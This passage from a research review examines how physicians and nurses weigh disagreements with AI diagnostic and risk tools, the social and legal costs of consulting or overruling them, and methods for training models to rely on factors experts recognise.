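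The experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, in which most participants were nurses, appears to show the opposite, but the researchers had made more than half of the recommendations wrong. Participants rejected 374 wrong recommendations and 112 correct ones, so 77% of their rejections were justified. If they had rejected the same proportions of right and wrong advice from an AI that was right 95% of the time, only about 14% of their rejections would have been justified. People would probably reject less advice once they had seen how accurate that AI was, but a high share of justified rejections is still weak evidence of the user's skill.

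*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reported that experienced clinicians trusted AI less, but their behavior did not consistently reflect this. Five studies in the review found that experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts, and five found no clear relationship.

Two studies in the review found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect recommendations, but this could be because they follow all advice less often. To show that experts can tell good advice from bad, a study would also have to find that they still accept the good advice. An exploratory analysis by Choudhury and colleagues comes closer to showing this. It found that the gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations was larger among clinicians with more than ten years of experience. However, the gap was smaller in the cases that participants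 found harder, where they most need to recognise bad advice.

Bad advice can make even experts much less accurate, although they resist it better than others do. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a study of mammograms in which very experienced readers gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers were correct 79.7% and 19.8% of the time, respectively.

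### Physicians with language models

Early trials of language models in medicine are now mostly of historical interest. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American physicians worked through diagnostic cases around the start of 2025 with a customised version of GPT-4. They scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the model after forming their own view, and 85% when they saw its answer first. The model alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures).

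The researchers also noticed that the model's supposedly independent opinion seemed to move closer to the physician's when its input included the physician's answers. This would make disagreements rarer and agreement less informative.

Another trial with an older model, GPT-4o, measured how often physicians reach the AI's wrong diagnosis without seeing it, which most other trials leave out. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians interviewed simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who could not. Much of what looks like deference to a bad recommendation may therefore be the physician's own mistake. The difference was not statistically significant.

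Newer trials suggest that physicians still reject a lot of good advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult written cases. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three. Participants without AI were correct in 37.2% of cases, and those who saw GPT-5's suggestions were correct in 57.5%. GPT-5 alone was correct in 77.1%.

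In 178 cases, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Participants corrected their answer in 85 of these and stayed wrong in the other 93. Only one of 69 correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion, but this may be weak evidence that participants resist bad advice. The 69 seem to include every answer that was correct at the start, and GPT-5 probably agreed with most of them, so few participants would have received bad advice.

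*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of disagreement. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions, then saw answers with links to medical sources from Llama-4 Scout, a weaker model than GPT-5. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

| | Physician followed the model | Physician did not |
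|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong at first | 110 | 61 |
| Model wrong, physician right at first | 17 | 31 |

Physicians and the model disagreed in 219 cases. Physicians did not follow the model in 92 of these, and they were right in 31 of the 92 (34%). Across all 219 cases, they ended up with the correct answer in 141 and would have had it in 171 if they had always followed the model.

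Before giving a final answer, the physicians judged whether the model's sources supported its answer. This helped them somewhat. When they kept to their own view, they were right 41% of the time if they had seen no support for the model's answer, and 22% of the time if they had seen some. But an apparently supportive source made wrong answers more persuasive. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for the model's wrong one, and in only 8 of 23 where they did. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources at random, so some physicians may have rated a source as supportive because they already found the model's answer convincing.

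The benchmark study *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) now includes a randomised trial of GPT-5.4 in which 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans for cases that other doctors had referred to specialists. Physicians with AI did better than those without it. They still did worse than many AI systems alone, largely because they left out good recommendations the AI had made.

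The physicians also included appropriate steps that the AI had missed. The researchers calculated that if the physicians had added the AI recommendations they left out, their plans would have produced better results than either the physicians or the AI achieved. A physician can therefore add the model's recommendations to a plan with many parts without giving up their own, which is impossible when the two have named different diagnoses.

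### What a disagreement means as models improve

The same disagreement should affect a user differently as models become more accurate. Suppose a nurse is right about 80% of her patients, each prediction is either "will deteriorate" or "will not", and her errors are independent of the tool's. Here is what happens with 100 patients:

| | Tool right 70% of the time | Tool right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
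| Both right | 56 | 76 |
| Nurse right, tool wrong | 24 | 4 |
| Tool right, nurse wrong | 14 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 1 |
| Nurse right when they disagree | 24 of 38 (63%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |

She should usually keep to her own judgment when the weaker tool disagrees with her, and usually change her mind when the better one does. If she overrules the better tool every time they disagree, she will make 15 more mistakes than if she had always followed it.

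These conclusions do not require the errors to be independent. Even if the 95% tool were wrong only about patients she judged correctly, she would be right in 5 of 25 disagreements, or 20%. If she also made every mistake the tool made, she would never be right when they disagreed. With the 70% tool, she would be right in at least 60% of disagreements, however their errors overlapped.

A nurse who learned to work with the weaker tool could therefore overrule its replacement far too often, even though her habit was right for the old tool. She would also find it harder to learn from experience, because she would have only about four chances in 100 patients to correct the better tool. If she takes all four but also overrules it wrongly four times, the number of errors stays the same.

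She can still be right to overrule the tool. If she knows a decisive fact that it lacks, its average accuracy is a poor guide to this patient's case. Without such a fact, and if she cares only about being right and not who gets the blame, she needs to be more than 95% sure of her own answer. In the trial by Roser and colleagues, a vague feeling that the AI was wrong would rarely have justified that much confidence.

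An overall accuracy figure can mislead a clinician about a particular kind of prediction. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and a tool flags 40 of them and 40 others. Its predictions are correct for 950 patients, or 95%, but only half of its alarms are correct. Among the patients it does not flag, about 99% of its predictions are correct. If the clinician doubts an alarm, she should compare her confidence with the 50%, and if she is worried about a patient the tool has not flagged, with the 99%.

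## Who loses standing when a person and a model disagree?

A nurse who disagrees with a tool has to consider both which of them is right and how other people will judge her use of it. Colleagues may think less of her for consulting it, and a jury may blame her for ignoring it. Patients can also lose credibility when a doctor believes a score over their own account.

### The cost of consulting a tool

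Long before generative AI, doctors could lose standing by using a computer to help with a diagnosis. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, asked students to imagine being a patient with a possible ankle fracture or a possible blood clot. Some read about a doctor who made the diagnosis unaided, and others about a doctor who used a computer aid. Some of those who read about the aid were told it came from a prestigious medical centre. They also ran the experiment with 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room. Both students and patients rated the unaided doctor's diagnostic ability highest.

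Arkes and colleagues then gave 131 medical students a scenario in which a doctor used no computer aid, followed an aid's recommendation, or overruled it by treating the patient either more or less aggressively than it recommended. These students also rated the unaided doctor highest, even above a doctor who consulted the aid and overruled it.

People seem to object more to a doctor using a computer than to a doctor needing help. ECRI's *Why Are Patients More Concerned When Physicians Use Decision Support Tools?* (2013) summarises a later study by some of the same researchers, in which patients rated doctors who decided alone or asked colleagues more positively than doctors who used an electronic tool.

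Clinicians judge each other in a similar way. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), Yang, Dai and colleagues had 276 clinicians from Johns Hopkins hospitals read about a doctor who recommends a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The recommendation was the same in all three versions, but the doctor either used no AI, used generative AI to make the decision, or used it only as "an additional level of verification".

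| Average rating | No AI | AI as main aid | AI as a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 3.79 | 4.99 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 3.71 | 4.94 |
| Quality of the healthcare experience (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 3.08 | 3.72 |

Describing the AI as a check removed just over half of the penalty for skill and competence, and just under half of the penalty for the healthcare experience.

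Some of this penalty may be reasonable, since a good recommendation from a doctor who used AI may show only that the AI is good. But the skill rating was an average of two questions, one of which asked how appropriate the recommendation was. Yang and colleagues report that answers to the two questions were closely correlated (0.86), so the clinicians probably thought less of the recommendation itself when AI had contributed to it, which is harder to defend because the recommendation had not changed.

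The clinicians were also lukewarm about AI. They rated its usefulness for accurate assessment at 4.30 out of 7, just above the midpoint, and a version customised for their own hospitals at 4.96. They were all volunteers from one health system. They took part in August and September 2024, when AI models were much weaker than they are now, so clinicians may have become more accepting since.

The public's reaction is milder. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a fictitious family doctor. For three of the four groups, the advertisement mentioned that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. This table shows how far each version lowered the ratings, measured in standard deviations (researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one):

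| | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Empathy | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

By the same measure, the competence penalty among the Johns Hopkins clinicians was about 1.6 when AI was the main aid and 0.7 when it was a check. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because an advertisement that mentions AI reveals much less than a description of a doctor using it to choose a drug.

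*Reservations about physicians who use artificial intelligence* (University of Würzburg, 2025) suggests that people may worry about doctors trusting AI blindly. This can't be the whole explanation, because people also rated the doctor lower when the AI was used only for administration, and the differences between the three uses of AI were not statistically significant.

Patients may be more forgiving of a doctor they already know. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI, and some would see it as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. Several based their trust on years of personal contact, which patients don't have with a doctor they see only in an advertisement.

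The penalty also exists outside medicine. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, which found that people who use AI at work both expect and receive worse evaluations of their competence and motivation. In one experiment, described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a coworker or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups, whatever the employee's age, gender or job.

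In another of these experiments, the penalty disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails. People who often used AI were also less likely to consider its users lazy. The penalty may therefore shrink as more people use AI. *Inspired or entitled?* similarly argues that knowing someone uses AI reveals less about them once AI is standard practice.

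These experiments measured what people think of someone who consults a tool at all. Only the medical students' scenario in 2007 involved a disagreement.

### The cost of a bad outcome

Once a doctor has seen a tool's advice, there are four possible combinations of decision and outcome, if we assume that either the tool or the doctor's own plan is right:

| | Tool's advice was right | Tool's advice was wrong |
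|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows it | Patient does well | Patient suffers harm, and the doctor can point to the tool |
| Doctor overrules it | Patient suffers harm, and a lawyer can point to the tool | Patient does well |

Patients rarely sue after a good outcome, so juries mainly see cases in which a doctor harmed a patient by following a model's bad advice or overruling its good advice. A doctor who saves a patient by overruling bad advice gets no verdict in her favour to offset those against her for overruling good advice.

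In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied how potential jurors judge a doctor's response to AI advice when the patient is harmed. About 2,000 American adults read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher rating means less risk of liability.

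The results are easiest to understand when they are grouped by the dose the doctor gave:

| Doctor gave | AI had recommended this | AI had recommended the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Following the AI raised the participants' rating of a doctor by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended that dose. These participants judged a doctor who followed unusual AI advice slightly more favourably than one who rejected it and gave the standard dose, although legal scholars had feared that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following such advice.

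A replication found the same pattern, but the AI's advice mattered much less. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) report giving the scenario to 1,202 American adults in 2023. Following the AI added 0.42 points and giving the standard dose added 0.29, both less than half the earlier effects. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, there was no longer a clear difference between accepting and rejecting its advice. The researchers emphasise that the pattern has lasted, which is true of its direction but not its size. They also changed the wording of the question and recruited people through a different company, so the smaller effects may overstate how much the public's view of AI has changed.

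The replication included 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These physicians were more lenient than the lay participants. Even their lowest average rating, for a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose, was 5.31. Following the AI raised their ratings by about half a point on average, compared with about 0.2 points among 1,358 German lay people.

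Experiments on radiologists' mistakes measured verdicts instead of ratings. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one of its two cases, a patient was suing a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% of the jurors sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Disagreement with the AI therefore hurt the radiologist's defense much more than agreement helped it.

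The jurors had some reason to be harsher. A correct warning shows that the bleed was detectable and gives the radiologist a chance to look again. But the jurors saw only the one warning that turned out to be right. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 scans, 20 of which show a bleed, and flags 19 of those 20 along with 49 healthy scans. Nearly three quarters of its warnings are false, so a radiologist who does the job well has to dismiss most of them. A juror who hears about a single dismissed warning will probably not think of the others.

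Telling jurors the AI's error rates helps the radiologist. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, half of jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did if they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, error rates also made jurors less severe towards radiologists who had disagreed with the AI.

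How the radiologist used the AI also affected whether jurors assigned blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a follow-up in which an AI had flagged the scan and the radiologist again concluded that there was no bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, 75% of the jurors found the radiologist at fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Forming an opinion before seeing a tool's prediction may therefore protect professionals from blame as well as from automation bias, although the extra reading takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

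A tool can also reduce the blame its user receives. ECRI reports that patients who thought less of a doctor for using an electronic aid were still less likely to blame the doctor for a bad outcome.

All of this evidence comes from people who read short descriptions of imaginary cases. They did not hear opposing experts or deliberate with other jurors. Most malpractice claims also settle before a jury hears them, though Tobia and colleagues point out that lawyers negotiate settlements with the likely verdict in mind.

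### When a score outweighs a patient's word

Doctors usually have some influence over whether and how they use a tool, while patients often do not know it exists. In the United States, software called NarxCare scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids, and doctors and pharmacists can see the score when deciding whether to prescribe or dispense the drugs.

Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, discusses Kathryn, who had never misused drugs. She was in hospital with severe pain from endometriosis in July 2020 when staff discharged her, still unwell, because of high risk scores in her records. Pharmacies refused to serve her, her gynaecologist stopped treating her, and nothing she said about her own history could outweigh the scores.

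The philosopher Pozzi analyses the case using Miranda Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice, which occurs when a listener gives a person less credibility than she deserves because of a prejudice about her social identity. For example, a doctor might take a woman's report of pain less seriously than a man's. Pozzi argues that doctors treat the risk score as a sign of the patient's trustworthiness. A wrong score then reduces the credibility of the patient's account, which may be the only evidence that could correct the score. This matters most for conditions such as chronic pain, where a doctor often has no scan or blood test to go by.

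The score can be wrong for reasons the patient could easily explain. *Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023) lists some facts that raise it, such as travelling a long way to a doctor or pharmacy and having several prescribers. These can be signs that someone is collecting prescriptions from many doctors, but they are also normal for people who live in the countryside or have a complicated illness.

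Suppose that 5% of patients misuse opioids, and that 60% of patients who misuse them travel a long way for their medication, compared with 20% of other patients. Learning that a patient travels far should raise the estimated risk of misuse from 5% to about 14%. But if everyone in the patient's village has to travel far, the distance is not evidence of misuse, and the estimate should stay at 5%. A doctor can learn this by asking where the patient lives. The company that makes NarxCare does not disclose how it weighs such facts, so the doctor cannot work out how much to correct the score.

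A flawed score can also do harm on a larger scale than one prejudiced doctor. BMJ's *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?* (2023) gives this as a reason not to base judgments of credibility on such a score. Kathryn might have found another doctor who believed her, but that doctor could have been shown the same score.

Researchers can discount people's objections in a similar way by calling them algorithm aversion. *Accuracy is not enough* criticises existing research for dismissing this aversion as an irrational result of cognitive biases. A person who objects to a prediction may know a fact about the case that the algorithm lacks, even if the algorithm is more accurate on average. She may also accept the prediction but think it answers the wrong question, since a risk of misuse does not show whether someone is in pain. Labelling her objection as aversion treats it as a psychological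 symptom and lets researchers avoid checking whether it is true.

However, some objections are wrong. Most of the bail judges who overruled an algorithm did worse than it would have, even though they had legal experience and could see the defendants. Some patients who misuse opioids deny it, so a denial alone is weak evidence. Pozzi accepts that doctors need not take everything patients say at face value.

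Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, develops this into a reply to Pozzi, arguing that giving someone's testimony less weight is not unjust in itself. Passengers care a great deal about flying safely, but ignoring their views on how to fly the plane is not an injustice. If a well-tested score predicted addiction more accurately than patients and doctors could, giving it more weight than their opinions might be right, and insisting on the human view would give people an authority they had not earned. Hummel adds that a doctor who defers to a score out of automation bias makes a mistake but does not necessarily act from prejudice, which Fricker's concept requires.

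Hummel nevertheless agrees with Pozzi about NarxCare because of the evidence on its accuracy. Independent researchers have not validated it well enough. One study of a component of the score also found that the patients it wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. The score may therefore cast doubt on some of the people who most need treatment.

Pozzi and Hummel disagree mainly about who has to provide evidence. Hummel wants critics to show that a tool's users are ignoring relevant knowledge before calling this an injustice. That is a fair demand of a philosopher writing a paper, but a patient in Kathryn's position cannot run a validation study. It seems more reasonable to expect the developer to show that the score is accurate before doctors use it against anyone's word, and doctors to check any specific explanation a patient offers.

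### Avoiding, hiding and giving in

A doctor can most easily avoid her colleagues' disapproval by not using an optional tool. Yang and colleagues suggest that worries about reputation could slow adoption, but they measured only what clinicians thought of an imaginary colleague, not whether those worries led anyone to use AI less.

There is better evidence that people can miss out on work because they use AI. In one of the experiments by Reif and colleagues, 1,718 people acted as managers, choosing between job candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did, and were paid according to how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI themselves tended to choose candidates who did not use it either, while those who used it often were more likely to prefer the daily users. So whether avoiding AI helps a worker depends on who is judging. *How Employee–AI Collaboration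 Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* also found that people were less helpful to colleagues who worked with AI.

Someone who wants the tool's help without the disapproval can use it secretly. When 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard at work, those who imagined using AI said they would be less willing to tell others about it. Reif and colleagues measured only this intention and did not observe anyone hiding their use. If doctors do hide it, two who consult the same model and agree with it would seem to a third to have reached the same opinion independently, and the third would have no reason to suspect that they shared an error.

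A doctor who cannot avoid using an AI tool or hide that she used it may follow advice she does not believe because overruling it is riskier for her. Suppose jurors would hold her liable for 40% of the injuries that occur when she follows the AI and 60% of those that occur when she overrules it. She thinks the AI's treatment would harm 14 patients in 100 and her own would harm 10. On average, she would be liable for 5.6 injuries per 100 patients if she followed the AI and 6 if she overruled it, so she can slightly reduce her legal risk by choosing the treatment she expects to harm four more patients.

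These percentages are invented, and the mock-jury experiments tested only what jurors think, not whether jurors' views affect doctors' decisions. Tacconelli and colleagues expect any such influence to be mostly indirect, through hospital policies and insurers.

Opioid prescribing is the closest real example. Some states require doctors to consult the prescription records, and Pozzi reports that a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks being labelled an overprescriber and even losing her licence. A doctor who wrongly refuses the drugs faces no comparable penalty. In one study Pozzi cites, clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients whose records looked worrying, except for acute conditions they could verify. Another study found that these systems had led doctors to turn away more patients.

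Not all of those refusals are defensive, because some doctors presumably believed the records and some patients were probably at real risk. To tell which refusals were defensive, researchers would have to ask doctors what they thought of each patient before showing them the score. The distinction also matters to anyone who evaluates the software by how often doctors act on it, because a doctor who refuses out of fear looks the same in the data as one who refuses because the score was convincing.

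## Can a model be trained to reason as experts do, and what is lost?

Developers can try to prevent some conflicts between tools and users by training models to rely on factors that experts already recognise. Such a model may be easier to believe, because people judge a model's reasons by whether those reasons fit their own beliefs. It need not be less accurate, because very different models often fit the same data equally well. *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997) mentions a computer search that found over 25,000 decision trees (flow charts of questions) consistent with the same 20 examples.

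When factors in the data are correlated, developers can often choose which one a model uses. Suppose older patients at an American hospital catch more infections. Nearly everyone over 65 has Medicare, the public insurance for older people, so a model could predict infections about equally well from age or from insurance. A doctor would accept age as a reason but probably question insurance, which is only a stand-in for age. A model that used insurance would also start making mistakes if the government changed who qualifies for Medicare.

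### Favouring the factors experts know

Wang, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Credible Models*, designed a training method that would choose age. It applies to linear models, which give each factor a weight and add up the weights of the factors a patient has. Wang and colleagues call a linear model credible if it meets two conditions:

- Within a group of correlated factors that help to predict the outcome, the model spreads its weight over the factors experts know and gives weight to few or none of the others.
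- The model predicts about as well as models trained by other standard methods.

This makes credibility a property of the model, whereas elsewhere it has meant whether users believe the model. A model could meet both conditions without convincing any doctors.

Training software looks for the weights that minimise the model's errors plus a penalty for large weights. The penalty discourages the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. When two factors are interchangeable, it also affects how the weight is divided between them. The LASSO penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, which leaves few factors in the model but makes the choice between interchangeable ones arbitrary. The ridge penalty adds up the squares of the weights, so it is smallest when interchangeable factors share the weight equally.

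Wang and colleagues call theirs the expert yielded estimates (EYE) penalty. Experts first mark the factors they know to be important. Let U be the total size of the weights on all the other factors, and let K² be the sum of the squared weights on the known ones. Then:

EYE penalty = U + √(U² + K²)

Suppose that everyone over 65 in the hospital's data has Medicare and nobody younger does. Being over 65 and having Medicare are then the same column of data, and only their combined weight affects the predictions. If the best combined weight is 3, the penalties for different ways of dividing it are:

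| Weight on age | Weight on Medicare | LASSO | Ridge (halved) | Simple mixture | EYE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.63 | 3.62 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.24 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 6 |

The EYE penalty is lowest when age gets all the weight. The "simple mixture", the obvious way to combine the two older penalties, uses the squares of the weights on known factors and the sizes of the weights on unknown ones. It fails here because squares grow quickly. Once the weight on age passes 1, adding weight to Medicare increases the penalty less than adding it to age, so the additional weight goes to Medicare, the stand-in for age.

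The EYE penalty favours age only slightly. Moving 0.1 of the weight from age to Medicare raises the penalty from 3 to 3.002. Wang and colleagues designed it this way so that experts' opinions would have as little influence as possible where the data contradict them. If the two factors were not quite identical and Medicare predicted infections slightly better, the model would give Medicare some weight. If experts had marked both factors as known, the penalty would be lowest with the weight split equally, and if they had marked neither, it would work like LASSO.

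### Infections and deaths in intensive care

Wang and colleagues tried the method on two sets of patients. In the first set, which covered 143,602 hospital stays, the task was to predict each day which patients would catch *Clostridium difficile*, a serious gut infection. The data had 4,739 factors, including 264 known risk factors. In the second, the task was to predict which of 4,000 intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using 130 factors, including 16 known risk factors.

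Overlap in the table is average precision, which is close to 1 if the known factors have the largest weights. A random ordering would score about 0.06 for infections and 0.12 for deaths. Accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training method | Infection: overlap | Infection: accuracy | Death: overlap | Death: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.204 | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.815 |
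| LASSO | 0.032 | 0.760 | 0.131 | 0.823 |
| LASSO, harsher on unknown factors | 0.033 | 0.764 | 0.300 | 0.810 |
| Ridge, harsher on unknown factors | 0.031 | 0.768 | 0.209 | 0.810 |
| Elastic net (LASSO and ridge combined) | 0.031 | 0.754 | 0.153 | 0.818 |
| Known factors only | 1 | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 |
| EYE with a scrambled list | 0.031 | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.792 |

The EYE models overlapped with the known factors about six times as much as the next best model for infections, and about twice as much for deaths. But an overlap of 0.204 is still low, and a doctor reading the infection model's largest weights would find many unfamiliar factors among them. The EYE models were also slightly less accurate than the best alternative, by 0.015 for infections and 0.008 for deaths.

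For the last row, the researchers marked factors as "known" at random, to imitate an expert who is wrong. The false list had little effect on which factors the infection model used or on its accuracy. The death model's overlap was high, at 0.589, which makes sense only if this figure measures agreement with the false list. Wang and colleagues suggest that the intensive-care factors are so closely correlated that many different subsets predict well. Most of these factors are the highest, lowest and average values of the same 37 measurements.

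A doctor should therefore not put much weight on a match between such a model's main factors and her own list. The developer gave the model a list like hers, and with data like these might have trained it to use a random list almost as easily. Like the deterioration score built from nurses' notes, the model partly reflects what clinicians put into it.

Nobody in this study asked doctors whether they believed the EYE models more.

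### Constraints on direction

The EYE penalty favours known risk factors, but the model can still give one of them a negative weight, so that having it lowers the predicted risk. A monotonicity constraint prevents this by requiring that predicted risk never falls when a known risk factor rises and everything else stays the same.

Pazzani and colleagues tested such constraints and did ask doctors. Their software learned rules for spotting early dementia from patients' age, education and answers to two memory tests. Without constraints, it produced some very odd rules, including one that classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street. Such conditions can come from chance patterns in small groups of patients, or arise when a strange condition and a sensible one fit the data almost equally well.

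The constraints removed these conditions without reducing accuracy. Over 50 trials, the rules were 90.7% accurate with the constraints and 90.6% accurate without them. When the researchers reversed every constraint, for example by requiring the likelihood of dementia to fall with age, accuracy dropped only to 88.1%. Accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to whether a model's reasons make sense.

Two neurologists rated how willing they would be to follow 32 sets of rules, on a scale from 0 to 10. One, who worked on the project and knew its aim, gave the unconstrained rules an average of 3.25 and the constrained rules 5.56. The other, who knew nothing about the project, gave them averages of 0.25 and 2.38. Both preferred the constrained rules, but an average of 2.38 suggests that the second neurologist would still not have used them. A later paper, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine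 Learning among Medical Experts*, reports the same preference with a second set of medical data.

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a modern model and data on 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. The unconstrained model sometimes predicted better ten-year survival for men with more advanced tumours, even after training on 68,345 patients. After surveying five clinicians, the researchers constrained the model so that predicted survival never rose as any of nine factors, including age and tumour stage, increased. The AUC was 0.77 with and without the constraints. The constraints improved accuracy only when the training data covered 100 or 200 patients, so with plenty of data the main argument for them is that clinicians find the model more sensible.

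### Training on experts' reasons

Experts can also mark the evidence in individual cases. In *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to neural networks that classify film and beer reviews. Annotators highlighted the words that justified each label, such as "miserable pacing" in a negative film review.

During training, the software measures how much the network relies on each short phrase in a review by removing the phrase and checking how much the prediction changes. It then penalises reliance on words outside the highlighted passages. It also penalises the network for remaining confident after all the highlighted words are deleted. When a review has no highlights, the software only encourages the network to rely on few words.

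The method did not always improve accuracy on the usual test reviews, but it significantly improved accuracy on new data from other sources. Misleading clues in the original data would explain this difference. Du and colleagues mention a network that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It would do well on test photographs from the same collection but badly on a wolf photographed without snow. Expert reasons can therefore make a model more accurate as well as more believable, but an ordinary test may not show the improvement.

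### When an implausible pattern is real

A pattern that seems implausible can be real. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this was true of the patients in the data. Hospitals usually sent people with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than average.

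If a hospital had used this pattern to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the treatment that was keeping these patients alive. The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct it, but could not see what else the networks had learned, so they chose a less accurate model that they could inspect.

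Caruana and colleagues later trained a model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on 4,352 others. The model adds up a separate curve for each factor, plus a few for pairs of factors, so a doctor can inspect and redraw each one. It was slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tried (an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression). It also learned the asthma pattern, along with similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

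A monotonicity constraint that prevented asthma from lowering the predicted risk would have hidden the problem without fully solving it. The model would probably have given asthma no effect at all, which is still wrong for a patient who goes home, because asthma raises the risk without intensive care. The team could not have estimated the size of that increase from the data, since few patients with asthma went untreated. They would also have had no reason to look for similar patterns, because they would never have seen the strange result.

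Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the original model suits a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will do under the care they normally get. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care. The doctor and the model disagree because the model predicts a different outcome from the one the doctor is judging. A test on old records would probably favour the original model over the repaired one.

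### What equal accuracy can hide

A pattern that seems implausible to experts can also be a real one they don't yet know about. Training a model to match existing knowledge may therefore remove patterns that experts could have learned from. Wang and colleagues' infection data suggest how much could be lost. A model limited to the 264 known risk factors had an AUC of 0.598, while most of the models that could use all the available factors scored at least 0.75. Much of the useful information was in factors not on the experts' list.

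How much a model loses depends partly on whether the data can overrule the experts. In *Knowledge-augmented Deep Learning and Its Applications*, Cui, Gao and colleagues (2022) distinguish between hard and soft ways of building knowledge into a model. The EYE penalty is soft, because strong enough evidence can still give weight to an unfamiliar factor. Pazzani and colleagues' constraints are hard, because no amount of evidence could have brought back a forbidden condition. Pazzani and colleagues planned to soften the constraints for this reason, and suggested that trying to explain violations might lead to new insights.

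The usual defence is that the constrained models were about as accurate as the others. That doesn't settle the matter, because two equally accurate models can differ in how many of the experts' mistakes they correct. Suppose that a doctor predicts whether 1,000 patients will survive and is right about 800 of them:

| | Unconstrained model | Model trained to match experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the doctor is right (800 patients) | 730 | 790 |
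| Right when the doctor is wrong (200 patients) | 120 | 60 |
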